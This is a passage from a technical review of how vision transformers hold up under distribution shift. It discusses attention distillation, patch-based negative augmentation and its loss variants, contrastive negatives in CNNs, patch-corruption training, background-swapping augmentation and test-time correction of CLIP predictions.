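$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss, and $A_{l,h}$ holds the attention weights of head $h$ in layer $l$. The KL divergence is zero when teacher and student distribute their attention identically. These students had to learn everything else, including the contents of the tokens, without the teacher. A third group trained from scratch without a teacher. Each group had three students that differed only in random seed.

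The copying worked almost perfectly, with an average divergence from the teacher of 0.017 on new images, compared with 1.65 for the fine-tuned students and 2.15 for those trained from scratch. Ponnock then divided each student's accuracy on shifted images by its accuracy on ordinary images of the same classes and averaged this ratio over ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-V2 and a set of sketches.

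| Training | Accuracy on ImageNet-100 | Share kept under shift |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 84.6–85.0% | 41.7–42.0% |
| Attention copied, stopped early | 82.5–88.0% | 43.7–47.8% |
| Attention copied, full schedule | 87.9–88.5% | 48.5–49.0% |
| Fine-tuned from the teacher's weights | 89.0–89.3% | 49.1–49.6% |

The rows differ in when training ended. An early-stopping rule ended a run once its accuracy had levelled off. The attention-copying students stopped after 145, 220 and 290 epochs, when they kept 5.8, 3.2 and 1.8 percentage points less than the fine-tuned students. When Ponnock let the same runs continue to 300 epochs, the gaps shrank to 0.4, 0.1 and 1.1 points, while the attention patterns barely changed. Most of the apparent deficit therefore came from stopping too soon.

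Ponnock also changed the attention directly by adding a penalty that pushed different tokens to attend to different places. At its strongest, the penalty changed how much attention varied between tokens by about half the difference between the attention-copying and fine-tuned students. At equal in-distribution accuracy, the average share of accuracy kept under shift changed by less than 1 point at every penalty strength, with no trend. Ponnock infers from this that the remaining deficit probably lies in the students' features rather than in their visible attention patterns.

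That inference concerns only the small remaining gap. Attention appears to matter more when the comparison is with training from scratch. Under natural shifts, students that copied only attention kept about 7 points more of their accuracy than students without a teacher, which is most of the benefit of inheriting all the weights. Some of this gain is associated with their higher in-distribution accuracy, and it does not extend to ImageNet-C, where the one scratch model that Ponnock tested kept 72.2% of its accuracy and the copying students kept about 71%. Even so, a good attention pattern seems to help a ViT learn features that are more reliable under natural shifts.

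The measured effect of training length also depends on how robustness is defined. Ponnock uses "effective robustness" for the ratio, whereas Taori and colleagues defined it as the distance from a fitted line. Longer training correlates with higher robustness under the ratio (0.98) but lower robustness under the fitted line (between −0.56 and −0.85). The second correlation is negative because accuracy under shift grows more slowly than the line predicts from the gain in ordinary accuracy. Comparisons between models trained for the full schedule are less affected, since their ordinary accuracy is similar.

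Ponnock limits the conclusions to small ViTs trained on ImageNet-100 with a single teacher, and notes that the study never measured the features. The penalty could push attention in only one direction, and three seeds are too few to rule out effects of a few points. In 2024, Alexander Li and colleagues found a similar gap in models 14 times as large, trained for a fixed number of epochs. Ponnock proposes training those models for longer. If the gap closed, training time would explain it in larger models too, but if it persisted, it would need a different explanation there.

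## Training models not to use the surviving features

More pre-training data makes a ViT more robust without targeting any particular feature. Qin and colleagues targeted the features that survive scrambling by penalising a ViT during training for recognising scrambled images. This method, patch-based negative augmentation, raised accuracy under distribution shift in almost every setting they tried, usually by about one percentage point. The gain is small compared with the 17 points that the P-Shuffle model lost on ImageNet-R.

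### The extra loss on scrambled copies

Most data augmentation is positive. A magpie flipped left to right is still a magpie, so the altered image keeps its label and the model learns to ignore the flip. Negative augmentation works with alterations that destroy the meaning of an image, and the model learns not to give the result its original label. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The model classifies a batch of ordinary images, which gives the usual cross-entropy loss.
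2. P-Shuffle, P-Rotate or P-Infill makes one scrambled copy of every image in the batch.
3. The same model processes the copies. A second loss is high if it treats them like the originals.
4. The training algorithm adds the two losses and updates the model's weights to reduce the sum.

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{neg}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the scrambled copies count. Qin and colleagues tried values of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 and found that 1.5 worked best for most models. In most experiments they applied the penalty in both pre-training and fine-tuning. When they combined it with a positive method such as Rand-Augment, they scrambled the image that Rand-Augment had already altered.

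### Three versions of the penalty

The uniform loss pushes the model to give every class the same probability on a scrambled copy. With $K$ classes and probabilities $\tilde p_k$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log \tilde p_k$$

averaged over the batch. Suppose there are four classes, and a scrambled magpie gets the probabilities (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), with "magpie" first. The loss is $-\tfrac14(\ln 0.7 + 3\ln 0.1) = 1.82$. The minimum is $\ln 4 = 1.39$, which the model reaches when it gives each class 0.25. The slope of the loss with respect to the score of class $k$ before the softmax is $\tilde p_k - 1/K$, or 0.45 for "magpie" and −0.15 for the other three. Training therefore lowers the magpie score and raises the rest.

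The L2 loss doesn't prescribe an answer. It rewards the model for any difference between its probabilities $p$ for the original and $\tilde p$ for the copy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{L2}} = -\lVert p - \tilde p \rVert_2$$

If the original magpie gets (0.91, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03), the two losses rank the possible answers for the scrambled copy differently.

| Probabilities for the scrambled copy | Uniform loss | L2 loss |
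|---|---|---|
| Still "magpie": (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 1.82 | −0.24 |
| Undecided: (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 1.39 | −0.76 |
| Confidently wrong: (0.03, 0.91, 0.03, 0.03) | 2.65 | −1.24 |

Lower is better in both columns. The uniform loss is lower for the undecided answer, which is the sensible response to an unrecognisable picture. The L2 loss is lower for a confident wrong answer, so a model trained with it could classify every scrambled magpie as a goldfish. Its accuracy on scrambled images would be low, but it would be confident in its answers, unlike a person who can't tell what the picture shows.

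The contrastive loss acts on the vector that the model computes just before its final classification layer. It pulls together the vectors of images from the same class and pushes all others apart. For image $x_i$ it is

$$-\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{j \in P_i}\log\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(x_i,x_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \in Q_i}\exp(\text{sim}(x_i,x_k)/\tau)}$$

where $P_i$ holds the other images of the same class in the batch, $Q_i$ holds all the other images plus every scrambled copy, and sim is the cosine similarity of two vectors. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Take one other magpie with similarity 0.8 and one scrambled copy with similarity 0.6, at $\tau = 0.5$. The loss is 0.51, and it falls to 0.18 if the similarity to the scrambled copy drops to zero.

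Without the scrambled copies, this is an existing method called supervised contrastive learning, which can improve a model by itself. To measure what the copies add, the baseline must also be trained with the contrastive loss.

### The gains

The table compares ViT-B/16 models with and without negative augmentation.

| Training | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
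| Plain | 77.6% | 6.7% | 50.8% | 20.3% |
| Plain + P-Rotate, uniform loss | 78.2% | 7.0% | 52.4% | 21.4% |
| Rand-Augment | 79.1% | 7.2% | 55.2% | 23.0% |
| Rand-Augment + P-Rotate, uniform loss | 79.3% | 8.1% | 56.4% | 23.8% |
| Rand-Augment + P-Rotate, L2 loss | 79.1% | 7.9% | 56.7% | 23.8% |
| AugMix | 78.8% | 7.7% | 57.8% | 24.9% |
| AugMix + P-Rotate, L2 loss | 79.0% | 8.3% | 58.8% | 26.0% |
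| Rand-Augment, ImageNet-21k | 84.4% | 28.7% | 67.2% | 38.7% |
| Rand-Augment, ImageNet-21k + P-Shuffle, L2 loss | 84.5% | 29.7% | 68.0% | 39.6% |

(For Rand-Augment with P-Rotate and the uniform loss, the paper prints a gain of 0.8 points on ImageNet-C, but the scores differ by 1.2.)

With negative augmentation, the plain ViT gains 1.6 points on ImageNet-C and 1.1 on ImageNet-R. The gains are similar when it is combined with Rand-Augment or AugMix, so it adds something these methods do not. It still helps after pre-training on ImageNet-21k.

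Some of the plain model's gain may reflect its higher in-distribution accuracy. Its ImageNet-1k accuracy rose from 77.6% to 78.2%. With the slope of 1.8 calculated earlier from the effect of Rand-Augment, that rise predicts a gain of about 1.0 point on ImageNet-R, close to the actual gain of 1.1. The Rand-Augment model with the L2 loss is better evidence because it gained 0.7 points on ImageNet-A, 1.5 on ImageNet-C and 0.8 on ImageNet-R with no change in ImageNet-1k accuracy.

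This training helps most on severely corrupted images. For the same model, the gain on ImageNet-C is 0.7 points at the mildest level of corruption and 1.7 to 1.9 points at the two most severe levels.

The largest gain came on a smaller dataset, CIFAR-100, which has small images in 100 classes. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, using P-Shuffle and the uniform loss only during fine-tuning. Accuracy rose from 91.8% to 92.6% on ordinary images and from 74.6% to 77.0% on a corrupted version of the test set.

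The claim of consistent improvement is nearly right. All twelve combinations of transformation, loss (uniform or L2) and positive augmentation improved results on ImageNet-C, but P-Shuffle with the L2 loss, when added to Rand-Augment, lowered ImageNet-R accuracy from 23.0% to 22.6%.

Qin and colleagues recommend the contrastive version, which scores highest of the three in most settings. But most of its advantage comes from the contrastive loss itself rather than the scrambled images. On the plain ViT, the contrastive loss alone raised ImageNet-R accuracy from 20.3% to 22.8%, and adding P-Rotate copies raised it to 23.6%. With ImageNet-21k pre-training, adding P-Shuffle copies to the contrastive loss raised ImageNet-A accuracy by 1.1 points but lowered ImageNet-R accuracy by 0.6 points.

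### Chance and extra computation

Scores vary between training runs of the same model, so differences of about a point could be due to chance. Qin and colleagues therefore trained each model in the table's ImageNet-21k pair four times. The gains on the three shifted test sets were 0.8 to 1.0 points, with standard deviations of at most 0.3, so chance is an unlikely explanation. They report no repeated runs for the other settings, where a gain of 0.2 or 0.3 points could be noise.

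Negative augmentation also doubles the number of images the model processes at each step. To check whether a larger batch explains the gain, the researchers doubled the plain model's pre-training batch from 4,096 to 8,192 ordinary images. Accuracy fell to 76.0% on ImageNet-1k and 19.3% on ImageNet-R.

The larger batch therefore isn't the source of the gain, but the control received less training than negative augmentation did. The researchers kept it at 300 epochs, so doubling the batch halved the number of weight updates, which alone could have lowered accuracy. A baseline with the doubled batch and 600 epochs would match negative augmentation in both updates and images processed.

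Another missing control is to replace the scrambled copies with other strange images, such as pure noise. Training a model to favor no class on any strange image might discourage overconfidence and improve robustness slightly. Comparing the results would show whether the gain from scrambled copies depends on the surviving features.

### Why the gains might be so small

All three losses reduced accuracy on scrambled images nearly to chance. If the surviving features caused most of an ordinary ViT's errors under shift, and the trained models had stopped using them, accuracy under shift should have risen by much more than a point. At least one of these assumptions must be wrong.

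Perhaps the surviving features cause few of the errors. An ordinary ViT may fail on an embroidered strawberry because it never learned what embroidered objects look like, however much it relies on texture. If so, penalising texture would help little, but a larger and more varied training set would help a lot, as ImageNet-21k did.

Or the models may still use these features on intact images and have learned to detect scrambling. Let $h(x)$ be the class scores of a model that relies entirely on the surviving features, and let $s(x)$ be 1 if an image is scrambled and 0 otherwise. Consider the combined model

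$$f(x) = \big(1 - s(x)\big)\,h(x)$$

On a scrambled image, all the model's scores are zero, so softmax gives every class the same probability and the uniform loss reaches its minimum. On any other image, including a drawing or a blurred photograph, the model gives the same answer as before, so it has not become more robust.

A ViT could learn such a detector fairly easily, since self-attention can pick up the signs of both transformations. P-Rotate breaks lines at the edges of blocks, and P-Infill duplicates patches. But detecting misplaced patches requires some knowledge of how patches normally fit together, so even this solution might slightly improve the model's use of arrangement.

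Qin and colleagues tested applying the penalty at only one stage of training. With ImageNet-1k, Rand-Augment, P-Shuffle and the uniform loss, applying it only during fine-tuning changed no score by more than 0.1 points, while applying it only during pre-training gave practically the full gain. The paper does not report whether the model with the late penalty also dropped to near-chance accuracy on scrambled images. If it did, it would be a real example of a ViT that rejects them and otherwise stays the same. A late penalty does not always have so little effect, since fine-tuning with the L2 loss alone raised ImageNet-C accuracy from 67.2% to 67.9% after ImageNet-21k pre-training.

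The best evidence that the models did more than learn to detect scrambling comes from images whose texture and shape belong to different classes. These images have no shuffled or rotated blocks, so learning to detect scrambling should not change how a model classifies them. Training with P-Rotate lowered the plain ViT's texture accuracy from 71.7% to 66.5% with the uniform loss and to 67.2% with the L2 loss. For the ViT pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, training with P-Shuffle lowered it from 57.5% to 56.4% with the uniform loss and to 54.7% with the L2 loss. The models therefore seem to use texture somewhat less on unscrambled images.

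But this test is a rough measure, because texture accuracy also falls if a model only gets better at recognising shapes. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also reports that the usual conflict images give an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 a texture preference of 0.77, while a redesigned test set gives 0.49. On the usual images, adversarial training also produces a larger measured shift towards shape than methods meant to promote the use of shape. A drop of 5 points could reflect a partial change in the features a ViT uses, but it can't show how large that change is.

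The penalty may also have been too weak to do more. The surviving features are useful on ordinary photographs, so a model that stopped using them completely would probably lose in-distribution accuracy. Qin and colleagues tried no $\lambda$ above 1.5 and chose its value by performance on held-out validation data. If that data consisted of ordinary photographs, they would have passed over any value that raised accuracy on drawings but lowered it on photographs.

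### A stronger penalty in CNNs

Ge, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Contrastive Learning Using Negative Samples with Diminished Semantics*, did try stronger penalties, in CNNs that learn without labels. Their main method, MoCo, trains a network to match two altered copies of the same photograph and tell them apart from other photographs. They added a negative image tiled from randomly chosen patches of the photograph. In simplified form, the loss for a photograph with vector $z$ is

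$$-\log\frac{e^{z^\top z_p/\tau}}{e^{z^\top z_p/\tau} + e^{\alpha z^\top z_{ns}/\tau} + \sum_n e^{z^\top z_n/\tau}}$$

where $z_p$ belongs to the matching copy, $z_{ns}$ to the patch image and $z_n$ to the other photographs. A larger $\alpha$ penalises similarity to the patch image more heavily. After training on 100 ImageNet classes, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the network's features and tested it.

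| Penalty | Ordinary photographs | ImageNet-C | Sketches | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 43.1% | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| $\alpha = 2$ | 79.4% | 45.1% | 31.8% | 34.8% |
| $\alpha = 3$ | 75.6% | 44.5% | 34.0% | 36.9% |

With $\alpha = 3$, accuracy falls by 2.3 points on ordinary photographs but rises by 5.8 on sketches and 4.0 on renditions, a clear gain in effective robustness. One would expect this pattern if the penalised features are useful on photographs but unreliable in drawings.

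The loss of accuracy on photographs seems to come mostly from confusing similar classes. For dogs, accuracy at naming the breed fell from 72.9% to 67.6%, but accuracy at recognising that the image shows a dog hardly changed (97.8% to 97.7%). Two breeds can have almost the same outline but different coats, and the penalty makes the network rely less on coats.

The patch images contain sharp horizontal and vertical seams, which a single convolutional layer could find, so Ge and colleagues varied the patch size at random to make a fixed pattern harder to exploit. They then measured the similarity between the network's features for photographs and for synthetic textures generated from them. These textures have no seams and were not used to train this network. The average similarity was 0.41 without the penalty, 0.35 with $\alpha = 2$ and 0.19 with $\alpha = 3$. A network that had only learned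 to find seams would not have shown this drop. The network could still have learned a broader distinction between pictures with and without an object. At $\alpha = 3$ the similarity between matching copies also fell by 0.07, so part of the drop may be a general change in the features.

A colour experiment tests the effect on intact photographs more directly. MoCo normally changes the colours of its training images at random, because otherwise the network can match two copies by their colours alone and learns little else. Without the colour changes, the network reached 70.4% accuracy on the 100 classes. Patch images have almost the same colours as the photograph, so using them as negatives penalises matching by colour, and adding them raised accuracy to 76.4%. Here the negatives clearly changed which features the network used on intact photographs.

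These results make it plausible that the surviving features partly cause the unreliability under distribution shift. They may not hold for ViTs trained on labels, and the effect was smaller when Ge and colleagues used all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with $\alpha = 2$. Accuracy then rose by 0.3 points on photographs and by 1.1 points on both sketches and ImageNet-R, about the same as in Qin and colleagues' experiments.

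Existing methods are enough for a similar test on ViTs. A ViT could be trained with P-Rotate at several values of $\lambda$, including some well above 1.5, and tested on seamless textures and ImageNet-R. If accuracy on the textures stayed high, the model would only be detecting scrambling. If texture accuracy fell and ImageNet-R accuracy still rose by only a point, the surviving features would explain little of the accuracy lost under distribution shift.

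### Keeping the answer when patches are missing

In *Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers by Reducing Sensitivity to Patch Corruptions*, Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023) train a ViT to keep its answer when patches change. They find that transformers can be too sensitive to individual patches. In one example, replacing 10% of the patches with random noise reduced a model's confidence in the correct class from 63.8% to 17.3%.

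During training, a small second network picks the 10% of patches whose loss would disturb the ViT most, often an animal's face, and replaces them with noise. The ViT learns to classify the intact image and to keep its internal features $F_l$ in each of its $L$ layers close to those for the damaged image $\hat x$:

$$\min_F \max_C\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}(x) + \frac{\lambda}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\lVert F_l(x) - F_l(\hat x)\rVert^2\Big]$$

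The second network $C$ is trained to make the differences large, and the ViT $F$ is trained to make them small. The setup resembles adversarial training, but $C$ only selects which patches to replace and doesn't compute changes to individual pixels.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to two transformer designs that were already unusually robust. In the larger version of one, ImageNet-A accuracy rose from 28.5% to 32.1%. In the other, it rose from 39.6% to 41.1%, and mean corruption error on ImageNet-C fell from 46.1 to 44.5. Replacing patches at random reduced the error only to 45.6, so the choice of patches provides most of the benefit. The error also fell by 1.3 without the noise corruptions, so the improvement isn't limited to noise.

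These gains are comparable to those from negative augmentation, even though negative augmentation penalises a model for keeping its answer and this method rewards it. The two methods are compatible because noise in 10% of the patches leaves the magpie recognisable, so the model should keep its answer, but no experiment has combined them.

Researchers still disagree about how a model should respond to shuffled patches. *CODI* (2026), a method for training ViTs without labels, reports slightly higher accuracy than its baseline on shuffled patches and counts this as improved robustness. A model trained with negative augmentation would do very badly on the same test.

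### Changing the background or the class token

If a model relies too much on a particular feature, such as the background, one can also remove that feature's correlation with the label from the training data. *ForAug*, by Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025), cuts the object out of each ImageNet photograph, fills the hole with plausible background, and pastes the object onto another photograph's background at a random position and size. Six trained classifiers help choose each cut-out, so that the object is easy to recognise and the filled background gives little hint of the class.

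Detecting that an object was pasted does not help the model much here, because it still has to name the object, and the new background no longer indicates the answer. Nauen and colleagues report that a ViT-B trained with moderate augmentation improved from 77.6% to 81.1% on ImageNet, and that models gained roughly 2 to 19 points on tests of distribution shift. With the strongest standard augmentation, the same architecture stayed at 81.9% on ImageNet. The method also changes the position and size of objects, so the gains cannot be attributed to the new backgrounds alone.

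Other recent work changes the model. In *SVD-ViT*, Murata and Hotta (2026) favour foreground features by using singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of vectors. They report higher classification accuracy. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) change how patch tokens feed into the class token. They found that the token most similar to the class token lay inside the object's bounding box in 42.7% of images for a ViT, while a comparable measure for a ResNet gave 68.4%. They concluded that ViTs use background patches as shortcuts.

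Shi and colleagues removed the half of the patches most similar to the class token, which were mostly background, and accuracy did not fall. The model therefore did not need the background pixels as evidence, which suggests a different kind of shortcut from recognizing a cow by the pasture behind it. As they suggest, the model seems to have copied information about the object into tokens at background positions. Their remedy builds the class token only from tokens that stay stable under a smoothing filter. It improved results in tasks such as finding and outlining objects, but those tasks measure where the model stores information, not how accurately it classifies drawings.

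### Scrambled images at test time

*Panda* (Deng, Bao and colleagues, 2025) also uses scrambled images, but after training, to correct CLIP's predictions on damaged images. Noise or blur can shift the vectors of all images in the same direction, which makes CLIP choose certain classes too often.

Panda takes a batch of 100 test images, cuts them into patches, mixes all the patches together and assembles 10 new images from them. These contain pieces of many objects but have the same noise or blur as the originals. Panda averages their vectors to get $\bar n$ and subtracts a multiple of it from the vector $v_i$ of each test image:

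$$d_i = v_i - \beta\,\bar n$$

The researchers justify this with a model that has one feature and two classes. The feature is the sum of a class signal with variance 1 and an independent corruption signal with variance $s^2$. If the scrambled images' feature has correlation $r$ with the corruption and none with the class, the best choice is $\beta = r$, and accuracy becomes

$$\frac12 + \frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(\frac{1}{s\sqrt{1-r^2}}\right)$$

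With $s = 1$, accuracy is 75% without the correction and 83% with $r = 0.8$.

On the most severe level of ImageNet-C, Panda raised the accuracy of a CLIP ViT-B/16 from 24.5% to 26.2%. It also improved nine other test-time adaptation methods by 0.6 to 2.9 points. One of them, DeYO (2024), already used scrambled images, but differently. It compares a model's predictions for an image and its scrambled copy to test whether the original prediction is reliable enough to learn from.

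Panda's gain is about as large as that from negative augmentation, but it provides little evidence about the surviving features. Qin and colleagues scramble each image separately so that the copy still contains evidence for its class, which they want the model to ignore. In Panda, Deng and colleagues mix patches from many images to remove that evidence and keep the corruption. Subtracting the corruption can help with fog or noise that affects the whole batch, but CLIP can still recognise a magpie by its feathers.
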